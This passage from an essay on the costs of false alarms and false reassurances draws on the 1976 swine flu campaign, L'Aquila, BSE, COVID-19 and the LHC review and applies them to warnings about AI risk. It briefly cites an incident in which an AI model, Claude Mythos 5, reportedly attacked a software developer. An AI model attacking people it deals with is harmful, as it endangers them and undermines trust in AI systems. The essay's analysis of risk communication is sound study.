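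Vaccination began on 1 October. Within two weeks, three elderly people died soon after receiving the vaccine at the same Pittsburgh clinic. Several states suspended their programmes, although investigators found no sign that the vaccine had caused the deaths. In November doctors began to report cases of Guillain–Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis. The government halted the campaign on 16 December. By then more than 40 million people had received the vaccine, and the epidemic had not appeared.

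Later studies estimated that the vaccine caused about one extra case of Guillain–Barré for every 100,000 people who received it. That comes to roughly 400 cases, some 20 to 30 of them fatal. The government paid tens of millions of dollars in compensation, and Sencer lost his job within weeks after the new administration took office.

Neustadt and Fineberg criticised the government for drawing confident conclusions from thin evidence, and for deciding in March both to make the vaccine and to give it to everyone, when only the manufacturing had to start then. They did not fault it for taking the threat seriously. Some experts, eventually including Albert Sabin, the inventor of the oral polio vaccine, wanted to stockpile the vaccine and wait for signs that the virus was spreading. Sencer and a former colleague, Donald Millar, defended the campaign in 2006, arguing that flu could spread faster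 than health workers could vaccinate people, and that it is better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake.

Rough arithmetic shows why both sides had a case. The lowest estimate of the chance of an epidemic was 2 percent. If one epidemic in ten would be as deadly as 1918, and the campaign would prevent 15 percent of the 500,000 deaths in such an epidemic, it would save 150 lives on average, ignoring milder epidemics. That is several times the number it killed. If the chance of an epidemic was 20 percent, it would save 1,500.

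By October, however, the southern hemisphere's winter had passed without an outbreak of swine flu. If a coming epidemic had a four in five chance of appearing there during that winter, its absence lowers the 2 percent estimate to about 0.4 percent and the 20 percent estimate to about 5 percent. The expected saving falls to about 30 lives on the low estimate, no more than the number lost, and to about 360 on the high one. Sencer could not have made this calculation in October, because nobody yet knew about the risk of Guillain–Barré. But officials could have planned in March to reassess the evidence before the first injection, and Neustadt and Fineberg found that they had made no such plan.

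Many people have blamed the campaign for later distrust of vaccines, but nobody can measure how much of that distrust it caused. When a different swine flu did cause a pandemic in 2009, about 27 percent of Americans took the vaccine, compared with about 20 percent in 1976. The higher rate doesn't show the false alarm was harmless, because 33 years had passed and the new virus was already spreading.

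### Which of these conditions apply to AI

Most warnings about an AI catastrophe have no end date, so there is seldom a point at which the public can call them false. This may slow any cry-wolf effect. But no catastrophe has ever confirmed a warning, so nothing restores a speaker's credibility either. In this respect the AI debate is closer to Carnation, where the siren has only given false alarms, than to Oklahoma, where people sometimes see a tornado warning come true.

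The hurricane study suggests that a warning loses less credibility when people can see that the danger was real and happened to miss them. An AI incident that stops short of disaster, such as Claude Mythos 5's attack on a software developer, could show that the danger is real in the same way as a storm that turns north. A speaker who can point to such incidents probably loses less credibility when a year passes without a disaster than one whose case is entirely theoretical.

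A loss of credibility could do more damage in AI than it did in South Carolina. Residents who thought little of the governor's advice could still follow the storm on the Weather Channel. People who stop believing AI companies have fewer other sources of information, and outside evaluators such as METR depend on the companies for access.

The estimate of 1.3 percentage points per false alarm applies to households deciding whether to take shelter. It should not be used in a calculation about AI, because warnings about AI are mostly meant to make governments and companies act. Nobody has measured how they respond after a false alarm, but legislators who voted for a costly and needless delay may remember it much longer than a family remembers sheltering for ten minutes. The swine flu campaign is a closer comparison because a few officials made the decision, the precaution was expensive and did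 harm, and the blame fell on identifiable people.

Placing outside evaluators inside AI companies is like stockpiling a vaccine, while a long delay is like injecting it. The evaluators, the cheaper of the two precautions compared earlier, would produce evidence about whether a delay is necessary, whereas a long delay commits everyone to the larger cost immediately. Someone who calls for a delay can reduce the damage from a possible false alarm by stating at the start the date when the companies will review the decision and the evidence that would end the delay.

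## Estimating what a failed reassurance costs: L'Aquila, mad cow disease and COVID-19

A false reassurance can do more harm than a false alarm, because it can keep people inside a building that is about to collapse instead of making them leave home unnecessarily. Relatives of people who died in the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, say false reassurance kept their families indoors, and Italian courts were still ruling on who was to blame 15 years later.

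### L'Aquila, 2009

Small tremors began around L'Aquila in October 2008 and became more frequent over the winter, with about 100 in March alone. Most such *swarms* end without a major earthquake. *At fault?* (Hall, 2011) describes a study of swarms in three other parts of Italy, which found that a major earthquake followed a medium-sized shock within several days about 2 percent of the time.

Whether a 2 percent risk is low enough to ignore depends on what the precaution costs. The eventual earthquake killed 309 people in and around a city of about 70,000, or roughly 1 in 230. A typical resident who stayed indoors after a medium-sized shock therefore had about a 1-in-11,000 chance of dying within days. If a life is worth €3 million, which is within the range governments use, avoiding that risk is worth about €265, or nearly €90 a night for three nights. A night in the car costs most people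 less than that, while a hotel room and a day's lost wages cost more. Officials had a reasonable case against evacuating the whole city, but they did not have one for telling people in old, fragile houses that they had nothing to worry about.

Many families already took the simple precaution of going outside after a tremor. Vincenzo Vittorini, a surgeon, told Hall that whenever the ground shook at night during his childhood, his father led the family to a nearby piazza, where the children slept in the car.

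By March 2009 a local technician, Giampaolo Giuliani, was alarming residents with earthquake predictions based on radon gas, a method that seismologists do not accept. On 30 March the regional civil protection office announced it foresaw no more shocks, and a magnitude 4.1 shock struck that afternoon. Imperiale and Vanclay (2019), in *Reflections on the L'Aquila trial and the social dimensions of disaster risk*, quote a phone call in which Guido Bertolaso, the head of Italy's Department of Civil Protection, called that announcement "bullshit". Bertolaso then said he was sending the country's best earthquake scientists to L'Aquila as "more of a media move". He said they would explain that many small shocks release energy and so prevent a big one.

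The scientists met on the evening of 31 March. Earlier that day, Bertolaso's deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, had given a television interview whose message was very different from theirs.

| | Scientists, in the meeting | De Bernardinis, on television |
|---|---|---|
| **A large earthquake soon** | Unlikely, but impossible to exclude | "No danger" |
| **Meaning of the tremors** | They predict nothing | Favourable, because they discharge energy |
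| **What to do** | Strengthen buildings and plan better | Relax with a glass of wine |

A journalist suggested the wine and De Bernardinis agreed, which his lawyer later called a joke. The lawyer also said De Bernardinis, a hydraulic engineer, was only repeating what scientists had told him, but two of the scientists told prosecutors they strongly disagreed with the idea about energy.

The scientists issued no statement of their own, and according to *Lessons Learned from L'Aquila Trial for Scientists' Communication*, at least two television stations and a newspaper reported the interview the next morning as if it were the scientists' announcement. One of the scientists, Enzo Boschi, later wrote that they had not even minimally discussed what anyone should do. Imperiale and Vanclay call the meeting a political stunt, partly because two of the scientists phoned Bertolaso afterwards to report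 that it "went as instructed". Boschi says the scientists did not understand until later that the meeting's purpose was to calm people.

Shortly before 11 p.m. on 5 April, a magnitude 3.9 shock hit the city. Vittorini and his wife discussed whether to spend the night outside, remembered the official assurances and stayed in. At 3:32 a.m. a magnitude 6.3 earthquake destroyed their building, killing his wife and their nine-year-old daughter. Maurizio Cora, a lawyer, had taken his family outdoors after the shock on 30 March. After the 5 April shock, they recalled the same assurances and stayed at home, where his wife and two daughters died.

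Cora's account is unusually good evidence because it compares one family's behaviour before and after the reassurance. It isn't conclusive, since the second shock was slightly weaker and came late at night. Prosecutors blamed the reassurance for 29 deaths, about 9 percent of the total. They relied on relatives, whose memories may have been affected by knowing how the night ended. But the true number could be higher, because the 29 include only the deaths for which prosecutors brought charges.

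Anyone who believed that small tremors released energy and so made a big earthquake less likely had reason to feel safer after each one, including the tremor four and a half hours before the disaster. Someone who had heard only that a big earthquake was unlikely could still have taken that tremor as a warning.

In October 2012 a judge convicted De Bernardinis and the six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. The geophysics magazine Eos reported that an appeal court acquitted the scientists in 2014. The court convicted De Bernardinis over 13 of the deaths, cleared him over the other 16 and gave him a suspended two-year sentence. Italy's highest court upheld both decisions in 2015. Cartlidge (2015), in *Why Italian earthquake scientists were exonerated*, reports that the appeal judges accepted that official reassurances had kept some victims indoors, but held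 De Bernardinis alone responsible for those reassurances. The judges also saw no reason to think that the swarm had made a major earthquake more likely. The seismologist Francesco Mulargia called that scientifically false, saying that a swarm is an important warning sign even if 99 in 100 are not followed by a major earthquake.

Civil courts have disagreed about the same reassurances. One ordered the state to compensate victims' families (L'Unione Sarda, *L'Aquila earthquake, government sentenced to compensate the victims' families*). In 2024 another found no certain evidence that seven students who died had stayed indoors because of the reassurances. The students' families received nothing and had to pay almost €14,000 in legal costs (L'Unione Sarda, *L'Aquila earthquake*).

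Italian officials can get into legal trouble for warning too. In 1985 the head of civil protection, Giuseppe Zamberletti, evacuated several Tuscan villages after an earthquake swarm. No major earthquake followed, and he was investigated for causing panic. Boschi told Scientific American, in *Italian Seismologists on Trial for Manslaughter for Bad Quake Prediction*, that experts who alerted people to every shock would probably face charges of unjustified alarm. The false alarm did not end Zamberletti's career, and in 2009 he was president of the Major Risks Commission, the government advisory body that held the meeting in L'Aquila, although he did not attend.

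### Mad cow disease in Britain

In 1986 British vets identified a new and fatal brain disease in cattle, bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE). Government scientists soon traced it to cattle feed made from animal remains and concluded that it came from scrapie, a similar disease of sheep. People had eaten sheep with scrapie for some two centuries without apparent harm, so officials expected BSE to be harmless to people too. In 1989 a government working party judged the danger to humans remote, but added that the consequences would be extremely serious if it was wrong. That November the government banned the riskiest parts of cattle, such as the brain and spinal cord, from human food.

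In May 1990 scientists announced that a pet cat had died of a disease similar to BSE. Cats were not known to catch scrapie, so the death suggested that BSE might behave differently. The same month, the chief medical officer said that everyone could safely eat beef, and the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a burger in front of the cameras. In December 1995 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, said there was "no conceivable risk" from beef. The BBC's *Ministers 'misled' public on BSE* (2000) reports that he later regretted the statement.

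On 20 March 1996, fifteen weeks after his reassurance, Dorrell told Parliament that ten people had developed a new form of Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, and that BSE was the most likely cause. The new form has since killed 178 people in Britain.

It is hard to say how many of the victims would have lived if ministers had been more candid. People probably ate most of the infected material before the ban of November 1989, so giving up beef in 1990 would have been too late for many. The reassurances may have done more harm in slaughterhouses, by weakening the precautions that beef's safety depended on. The BSE Inquiry (2000), led by the judge Lord Phillips, found that the government had not told even the people who had to enforce those precautions that BSE might threaten humans. Workers who think a rule is a formality have less reason to remove every piece of spinal cord,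 and in 1995 inspectors found pieces still attached to carcasses that had been cleared for sale. The BSE Inquiry also criticised public statements that failed to explain that beef was safe only if the precautions were followed.

After the announcement, beef sales in Britain initially fell by about 40 percent, and the European Union banned British beef exports. The consultants DTZ Pieda put the net cost to the British economy at £740 million to £980 million in the first year. Most of that cost came from the disease, and a more candid government would still have faced much of it. The damage to trust is easier to attribute to the reassurances. The inquiry concluded that ministers had not lied, because they believed the risk was remote, but that their campaign of reassurance "was a mistake" which left the public feeling betrayed. This conclusion was a judgement rather than a measurement. The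 disease killed more than half as many people as the L'Aquila earthquake did, and nobody went to prison.

### COVID-19

On 14 January 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) passed on a preliminary Chinese finding of "no clear evidence" that a new coronavirus spread between people. Six days later, Chinese officials confirmed that it did. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) told Americans into February that the immediate risk to the general public was low. On 26 February President Trump said that the country's 15 cases would soon be "close to zero", and 16 days later he declared a national emergency.

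The CDC's statement was defensible if it referred to the chance that an average American would catch the virus that week. But people deciding whether to prepare needed to know the risk over the following month. If infections double every three days, they grow about a thousandfold in 30 days, so a tiny risk in February could become a large one in March. The low number of confirmed cases was also poor evidence of low risk, because faulty test kits meant the country was testing very few people.

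British ministers had believed their own assurances about beef. Trump, by contrast, told the journalist Bob Woodward on 7 February that the virus was deadlier than even severe flu, and said in March that he liked "playing it down" to avoid a panic. Nancy Messonnier, a senior CDC official, warned on 25 February that the virus would spread in the United States and might severely disrupt daily life. She was right, but she soon stopped appearing at the CDC's public briefings.

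Sen Pei and colleagues at Columbia University estimated that starting social distancing a week earlier would have prevented more than 30,000 American deaths from COVID-19 by early May 2020. Reassurances contributed to the delay, but so did the shortage of tests and the cost of closing businesses, and nobody can say how many deaths each caused.

The early advice on masks also discouraged a precaution, though it did not claim that the risk was low. On 29 February the US surgeon general, Jerome Adams, told people to stop buying masks because they were "NOT effective" in protecting the general public, and added that health workers needed them. Many people wondered why masks would protect a nurse but not a shopper. Officials gave the advice because hospitals were short of masks, trials outside hospitals had found little benefit, and most experts thought that people without symptoms seldom spread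 the virus. On 3 April the CDC recommended cloth face coverings, citing new evidence that people without symptoms did spread it. The WHO made a similar change in June. That month Anthony Fauci, the US government's best-known expert on infectious disease, acknowledged that the shortage had influenced the early advice.

The five weeks in which American officials discouraged masks probably did modest harm. In a later trial in 600 Bangladeshi villages, Jason Abaluck and colleagues found that promoting masks raised their use from 13 to 42 percent and cut symptomatic infections by about 9 percent. Most Americans seem to have accepted the new advice quickly. Within a week of the change, 62 percent of adults who had left home told a CDC survey that they had worn a face covering. The survey does not show that the reversal left trust intact, which experiments can test better.

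### When a reassurance is worth giving

A reassurance does good by sparing people precautions they do not need. Suppose it persuades a share s of the public to drop a precaution that costs C. Each of them saves C, but loses L if the harm comes, where L is the loss the precaution would have averted. Let K be the future protection lost because people trust the speaker less after a failed reassurance than they would have after silence. If p is the probability of harm, the reassurance does more good than harm on average when sC is greater than p(sL + K), which means when

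p < sC / (sL + K)

If a failed reassurance doesn't reduce credibility, K is zero and the limit is C/L, the basic threshold for a warning. Any loss of credibility lowers the limit. With C = 1, L = 100, s = 0.5 and K = 20, the reassurance is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is below 0.7 percent. In the earlier illustration with the same C and L, a warning was worthwhile only above 2.2 percent, because false alarms also reduce credibility. Between 0.7 and 2.2 percent, the speaker does better to state the probability without telling people to take or drop the precaution.

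K is probably large when a disaster follows soon after the reassurance. The earthquake struck six days after De Bernardinis's interview, which anyone could replay, so the public knew who had spoken and when. If a false alarm about AI has no end date, there may never be a moment that clearly shows it was wrong.

Even when it is clear who gave a reassurance, the harm it did can be hard to determine. The Italian courts disagreed about how many people had stayed indoors because of De Bernardinis, and the first court also convicted six scientists who had not said what he said. Scientists who lend their names to an official message can therefore be held responsible for what someone else said.

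K also depends on how the speaker behaves afterwards. Eiser and White found that concealing a mistake reduces trust far more than admitting it does.

### The reassurances that nobody remembers

L'Aquila, BSE and COVID-19 are famous because the reassurances failed, so they are evidence of how much damage a failure can do, but not of how often reassurances fail. On the figures in Hall's article, if officials had told 100 Italian towns not to worry after a medium-sized shock, they would have been right in about 98 of them. In those towns, families would have slept at home, schools would have stayed open, and journalists would not have reported on the reassurance.

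Public health officials have also given reassurances that proved correct and were then forgotten. In 2014 two travellers brought MERS, a coronavirus deadlier than the one that causes COVID-19, into the United States. The CDC said the risk to the public was very low, and nobody in the country caught it from them. An official who remembered that episode had some reason to expect the same outcome in January 2020.

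Anyone estimating the cost of a reassurance should therefore multiply the damage from a failure by the chance of one, and subtract the savings when the reassurance proves right.

A reassurance has to be judged by the evidence behind it, because a quiet outcome does not show that it was justified. If the tremors at L'Aquila had faded away, as most swarms do, De Bernardinis would still have been wrong to say that they were making the city safer.

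### The Large Hadron Collider

Before CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, started the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) in 2008, some people feared that its high-energy proton collisions would create a tiny black hole that would swallow the Earth. Two of them sued in Hawaii to stop it, Physics World reported. In a safety review commissioned by CERN, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) found "no basis for any conceivable threat". Dorrell had described beef in almost the same words, but the physicists had much better evidence.

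They started from cosmic rays, particles from space that have been striking the Earth since it formed. More than 3 × 10²² of them have hit with at least the energy of an LHC collision. About 10¹⁷ collisions would occur in each of the collider's two main detectors over its lifetime, so cosmic rays had already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes on Earth.

That record alone would not have been enough. By the rule of three, 100,000 harmless programmes leave room for a 3-in-100,000 chance of disaster. With about 6.7 billion people alive in 2008, that chance would mean 200,000 deaths on average. Using the Earth's survival as evidence is also a problem, because nobody would be here to ask the question if it had not survived. Ellis and colleagues therefore also considered the Sun, which has been through about a billion such programmes, and the stars in the visible universe, which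 have been through about 10³¹, with no sign that any collision had large-scale effects.

Critics of this argument had pointed out that a black hole made by a cosmic ray would move so fast that it might pass through the Earth, while one made in the collider could be slow enough to stay. Ellis and colleagues answered that an electrically charged black hole would stop inside the Earth or the Sun at any speed. An uncharged one would stop inside a white dwarf or a neutron star, which are far denser. If such black holes were dangerous, they would have destroyed those stars long ago, but astronomers can still see white dwarfs and neutron stars.

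The physicists also had arguments that did not depend on the stars. According to Einstein's theory of gravity, the collider could not make black holes. If it did, they should evaporate almost at once, although nobody has observed this process directly. A mistake in one of these arguments would not invalidate the others. This matters because the chance that a safety argument contains an error can be much larger than the tiny risk calculated from it, as Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg have pointed out. Four of the review's five authors worked at CERN, but outside physicists could check the cosmic ray measurements and the calculations.

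High-energy collisions began in 2010 and have done no harm. This is only weak evidence that the review was right, since a machine with a 1 percent chance of destroying the Earth would probably have left it intact too.

British officials had also relied on what looked like a long natural experiment. People had eaten sheep with scrapie for two centuries, but that was good evidence about beef only if BSE behaved like scrapie. The Independent reports that the inquiry called the scrapie theory reasonable but wrong, and blamed it for "unwarranted reassurance". The physicists looked for ways cosmic rays differed from the collider and found older evidence that covered those differences. The British government got evidence that BSE differed from scrapie when the cat died, but according to the inquiry it never told the public that the likelihood of a risk to humans seemed to have changed.

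A developer who argues that a new AI model is safe because earlier models did little harm is making the same kind of comparison. Collisions more powerful than the LHC's occur in nature, but there is no natural record of AI systems more powerful than the new one, so the developer has to identify how the new model differs from the old ones and find evidence that covers the difference. For example, if the new model can find security flaws that the old ones could not, years of harmless use of the old ones are weak evidence about what the new one will do.

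## Allowing for what the speaker stands to lose

An expert may know exactly how a new AI model differs from older ones and still say nothing in public. Experts risk looking foolish if they warn of a danger that never arrives, and they risk looking as if someone paid them if they play a danger down. Listeners hear only the statements that experts are willing to make, so they need some idea of what experts risk by making each kind.

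### Reluctance to warn of unlikely disasters

*Crying wolf: Warning about societal risks can be reputationally risky* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies with 5,342 participants. In the first, 397 Americans imagined being experts who saw a 5 percent chance that an extremely dangerous virus would emerge within three years. They could warn the public and recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine that would prevent all the harm. If the virus emerged and there was no vaccine, it would kill millions. Assuming two million deaths, the vaccine would save 100,000 lives on average, at $100,000 each, so the warning was well worth giving.

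Half of the participants learned that the public would know who had given the warning, and the other half learned that they would stay anonymous. On a scale from 1 to 7, willingness to warn averaged 4.56 in the named group and 5.25 in the anonymous group. Concern about blame averaged 4.12 in the named group and 2.90 in the anonymous group. The difference in willingness is moderate, and even the named group leaned slightly towards warning.

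If people are afraid of being wrong, they should be more afraid to warn of an unlikely risk than a likely one. To test this, the researchers asked 539 Americans to imagine warning of a storm with either a 1 percent chance of killing 100 million people or a 99 percent chance of killing one million. The expected number of deaths is about the same. Fear of blame averaged 4.39 for the unlikely storm and 3.65 for the likely one, and people were also more willing to give up a quarter of a month's income to warn anonymously about the unlikely one. Part of the difference may come from the size of the claim, since a storm that kills 100 million people sounds much stranger than one that kills a million. In a Chinese version, the 381 participants were more willing than the Americans to pay for anonymity for both storms.

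People with influence gave similar answers. The researchers asked 498 elected local officials in the United States to imagine writing a newspaper article about a threat to their town's revenue. Most leaned towards signing it, but less so when the threat was a 1 percent chance of losing $100 million than when it was a 99 percent chance of losing $1 million. In another study, 500 authors from leading machine learning conferences considered two AI risks that were equally important to prepare for. They worried more about being criticized for warning about the unlikely, severe risk (3.56) than for warning about the likely, moderate one (2.96).

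All of these people were imagining a warning, and it is easy to offer a quarter of a month's pay when the money is hypothetical. No journal appears to have published the working paper by December 2026, and no other team appears to have repeated its studies.

Some evidence comes from people who face the choice in their jobs. *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*, published in January 2026, includes a survey of 56 field epidemiologists. Fear of punishment or blame strongly affects whether people report outbreaks, according to 24 of them, and 22 said the same of pressure to keep quiet. Local officials may fear blame for the outbreak itself as well as for reporting it, so the survey does not isolate the fear of raising a false alarm.

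An online essay, *How much should the ideal person cry wolf*, describes a similar fear among people who work on AI safety. Its author had probably told people who asked that, as far as the author knew, nobody in the field had cried wolf over an early GPT model. The essay argues that anyone who replies this way accepts the idea that even one false alarm would be shameful. By the cost-loss rule, someone who warns about serious but unlikely risks and never raises a false alarm is probably warning too seldom.

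### Blame after a quiet outcome

A homeowner who buys fire insurance has not made a mistake if the house never burns down. But people often judge other people's decisions by how they turned out instead of by what was known at the time, which is called *outcome bias*.

Caviola and colleagues found that people considered a warning less justified if the harm did not occur than if it did. The same was true of a sample of judges and lawyers, whose work includes deciding whether someone acted reasonably. A little of this difference could be reasonable if they doubted the warner's estimate, but a single case in which the harm did not occur is only very weak evidence that the estimate was too high.

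An expert who correctly warns of a 5 percent risk will look wrong 19 times out of 20, while one who reassures the public about the same risk will look right just as often, however careless the reasoning. The reassurer may be punished severely in the remaining case, as the prosecutions after the L'Aquila earthquake showed. But the average penalties are equal only if the penalty for a failed reassurance is 19 times the penalty for a false alarm. Someone who expects to change jobs in two years has even less reason to worry about the rare failure.

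This seems to conflict with Eiser and White's experiments, in which managers of a nuclear plant gained trust by responding to a faulty alarm. The difference may be who pays, since the managers shut down their own plant, while the expert in the virus study asks everyone else to spend $10 billion. Nobody has tested this directly, but if it is right, experts have the most to lose when they ask other people to take expensive precautions, as they do in most AI warnings.

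Institutions can add to the fear by looking for a person to blame. *Investigators are human too*, a study of outcome bias in hospital error investigations, notes that recommendations after serious incidents mostly target individuals, through reminders or retraining, and seldom target equipment design.

In Caviola and colleagues' studies, people were more willing to warn of a risk when others could see objective evidence of it, such as an asteroid visible in the sky. When a risk did not materialise, people blamed the warner less and trusted them more if the warner had said how likely it was. An expert who believes a risk is unlikely but worth preparing for can protect both the public and themselves by saying both.

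### How reputation distorts advice

Economists have used models of *cheap talk* to study advisers who care about their reputation. In these models, a message takes no money or effort to send, and listeners cannot check it when they hear it. The models differ in what the adviser wants listeners to believe.

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) considers a listener who has to decide whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain. People become credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information. But an adviser with bad motives can do this too, and then use the reputation to deceive the listener when a lie is worth more than continued trust.

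An AI company whose reputation for candour is worth $1 billion has good reason to disclose a flaw that costs $10 million to fix, whether or not its managers are honest. But if a flaw would cost it $5 billion in delayed sales, only honest managers would disclose it. A hundred candid reports about small flaws are therefore weak evidence that the company would admit to a big one. Likewise, a campaigner's scrupulous record on minor risks is weak evidence that they would resist making an exaggerated claim that could raise a fortune.

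Sobel's problem is a dishonest adviser who sometimes tells the truth. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, consider an expert who has no stake in the decision and only wants to seem well informed. This expert may still be unable to give honest advice. In their simplest version, there are two possible states of the world, such as danger and safety, and the expert's evidence points to the right one with probability a. If p is the probability of danger that everyone starts with, the expert will report the evidence honestly only if

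1 − a ≤ p ≤ a

If the evidence is right 75 percent of the time, an expert who wants to turn out right will report it faithfully only when p, the chance of danger before seeing the evidence, is between 25 and 75 percent. Suppose p is 10 percent. Evidence of danger raises the chance to 25 percent, so danger is still less likely than safety, and the expert will say "safe" whatever the evidence shows. Listeners who understand this learn nothing from the statement, yet a 25 percent chance of disaster may be far above the threshold for a warning. If everyone already thinks danger is 90 percent likely, the same motive leads an expert who sees evidence of safety to say "danger".

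In more realistic versions, where evidence comes in many strengths, Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that complete honesty is almost never possible. Experts can convey only part of what they know, such as whether a risk looks higher or lower than people expected. In their main examples, experts shift their reports towards what people already believe, because people are more likely to attribute a surprising report to bad evidence.

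The bias can also go the other way. Experts who know how able they are have an incentive to exaggerate if listeners assume the probabilities they state are sincere. Able people tend to have better evidence and so hold more extreme views, which makes an extreme number look like a sign of ability. A researcher who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 95 percent, or at 0.01 percent, may be exaggerating to appear able.

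All of these results assume that listeners eventually see what happened and compare it with what the speaker said. With AI catastrophes, that may take decades. In the meantime, an expert's colleagues can judge only whether a claim sounds reasonable, which probably gives the expert more reason to say what those colleagues already think.

History offers some support for the idea that experts tend to understate risks. eceee's *The real reason some scientists downplay the risks of climate change*, an article based on a book about scientific assessments, covers acid rain, the ozone layer and the West Antarctic ice sheet, and concludes that the evidence points away from the common charge that climate scientists exaggerate. These three environmental topics cannot show how AI experts behave, and scientists may understate risks for reasons other than reputation. Price (2022), in *Risk and Scientific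 Reputation*, adds that someone who identifies a specific new danger may face disapproval both as a doomsayer and for holding unconventional views.

### When telling the truth looks like bias

Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, studies an honest adviser who shares the listener's goals but might be mistaken for a biased one. His main example is a social scientist who is not racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a poor way to address racism. If she said so, policy makers would think her more likely to be racist and would discount her advice on everything else. She may therefore recommend a policy she thinks is mistaken.

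The same reasoning applies to an adviser on AI who might be an alarmist. If a danger is real in 10 percent of cases and an honest adviser's evidence is right 75 percent of the time, evidence of danger raises the probability of danger to 25 percent, and evidence of safety lowers it to about 4 percent. An honest adviser warns when the evidence points to danger and reassures when it points to safety. Listeners think this adviser has an 80 percent chance of being honest and a 20 percent chance of being an alarmist who always warns.

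Suppose she warns and the harm comes. Out of 100 such advisers, 80 would be honest, and 60 of those would have seen the danger and warned. All 20 alarmists would have warned too. The chance that she is honest therefore falls from 80 percent to 60 in 80, or 75 percent, even though she told the truth and was right. If no harm comes, the chance falls to 50 percent, because only 20 of the 80 honest advisers would have raised that false alarm. A reassurance would have proved her honest even if disaster followed, because alarmists never reassure.

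The second adviser faces the opposite suspicion. He sees evidence of safety, but listeners think there is a 20 percent chance that he speaks for the industry and always reassures.

| What the adviser did | Chance of honesty if the rival suspicion is "alarmist" | Chance of honesty if it is "mouthpiece" |
|---|---|---|
| **Warned, and the harm came** | 75% | 100% |
| **Warned, and no harm came** | 50% | 100% |
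| **Reassured, and no harm came** | 100% | 75% |
| **Reassured, and the harm came** | 100% | 50% |

The two columns mirror each other, but the advisers' prospects differ because the danger is rare. When the first adviser sees evidence of danger, there is still a 75 percent chance that nothing will happen, so if she warns, her reputation will fall from 80 to about 56 percent on average. The second adviser's reassurance will almost certainly prove right, so his reputation will fall only to about 74 percent on average. Either adviser could reach a reputation of 100 percent by saying the opposite of what the evidence shows. If danger and safety had been equally likely to begin with, both reputations would fall to 69 percent on average.

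Suspicion also weakens the message. A warning from an adviser known to be honest would raise the listener's estimate from 10 to 25 percent, but one from the suspected alarmist raises it only to 18. A listener whose threshold is 20 percent would act on the first warning but not the second. The suspected mouthpiece's reassurance lowers the estimate to 5 percent instead of 4, a difference that would change few people's decisions.

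Whether an honest adviser gives in to this pressure depends on how much she cares about being heard later. Morris measures how bad a decision is by the squared gap between the listener's belief and the truth, which suits an audience whose members have many different thresholds. On that measure, the suspected alarmist in this example should still warn unless the next decision matters about 12 times as much as the present one, and the suspected mouthpiece should still reassure unless it matters about 140 times as much. Wanting to be useful later therefore gives an adviser reason to keep quiet mainly about small dangers. Morris points out that advisers also care about their reputation because of pay, promotion and political ambition, and for those reasons an honest warning can hurt them even when the danger is large.

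When some honest advisers keep quiet about danger, speaking up becomes worse for the reputations of the rest. Suppose half of the honest advisers who see danger reassure the listener instead. Alarmists then make up a larger share of those who warn, so the listener puts the chance that the speaker is honest at only 60 percent after a correct warning and 33 percent after a false alarm. If every honest adviser keeps quiet, only alarmists warn, and the listener learns nothing about the danger from either message.

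Listeners can allow for what a speaker stands to lose by asking which statement would get the speaker into trouble with employers, funders or friends, and then giving less weight to the one that is safer for the speaker. If half of the honest advisers hide evidence of danger, a reassurance leaves a 7 percent chance of harm instead of 4. Outsiders should keep this in mind when AI company employees reassure them. At an organisation whose donors fear AI, reassurances may be the riskier statements for the speaker. If half of the honest advisers there hid evidence of safety, a warning would mean a 13 percent chance of harm instead of 25.

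Morris's result depends on listeners suspecting a bias in one known direction. If they suspect bias equally in both directions, an honest adviser who can say only "danger" or "safety" has no reason to lie. When advisers have more than two options, however, they cluster in the middle. An AI expert who might seem an alarmist to one audience and a mouthpiece to another has good reason to make the noncommittal statement that the technology brings both risks and benefits.

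The fears that Caviola and colleagues recorded seem closer to the fear of being wrong in Ottaviani and Sørensen's account than to the fear of seeming biased in Morris's. People worried less about warning of a storm when it was 99 percent likely, whereas someone who feared seeming biased would have had reason to worry even about a warning that was sure to come true. Both fears may affect AI experts, but stating a probability helps an expert who fears being wrong more than one whom listeners suspect of having a motive.

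### Anonymous warnings and routine questions

Caviola and colleagues propose a system that would let experts warn anonymously. It would publish their estimates, arguments and evidence, along with their expertise and perhaps the type of organisation they work for.

Their first study probably exaggerates how much this would help, because the researchers told both groups that decision-makers would take the warnings seriously. Real decision-makers may trust an unnamed source less. If half the contributors to an anonymous system were alarmists, a warning in the worked example would raise the estimate from 10 to 13 percent, compared with 18 percent for a named adviser. The organisation running the system would have to check contributors' identities, and experts would have to trust it to keep their names secret. Even then, the evidence alone might identify an engineer on a team of five.

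Morris's analysis shows another drawback of anonymity. Concern for reputation leads honest advisers to hide what they know, but it also restrains biased advisers and helps listeners identify them. Anonymity removes that harm, but it also removes both benefits. A permanent pseudonym could keep part of each benefit, because listeners could check how well the same unnamed person's earlier statements had held up.

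Another proposal is to regularly ask experts about risks, including unlikely and speculative ones. An engineer who answers a required question is harder to accuse of seeking attention than one who volunteers the same answer. Regular questions also make changes easier to notice. If 5 of a company's 100 safety staff reported a serious concern in March and 30 did so in June, the company would have reason to investigate, even though no individual had raised an alarm. This is only a suggestion so far, and it would work best if the answers were confidential.

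The wording of the question also affects what people report. In the survey that Karanam describes, AI researchers in more than 90 countries answered the question "What worries you most about AI?" A researcher who worried most about misinformation, but also saw a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, could answer honestly without mentioning the catastrophe. Routine questions about risk should cover the probability and severity of each danger separately. They should also cover which feared dangers now look less likely, so that people with good news can report it without seeming to do their employer a favour.

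### Joint letters

In Caviola and colleagues' fifth study, people were much more willing to warn of an unlikely disaster if others had already done so. In the researchers' simulation of experts with different views of a risk, the few who thought a disaster very likely, or who cared least about their reputation, spoke first and set off a cascade of warnings from the others.

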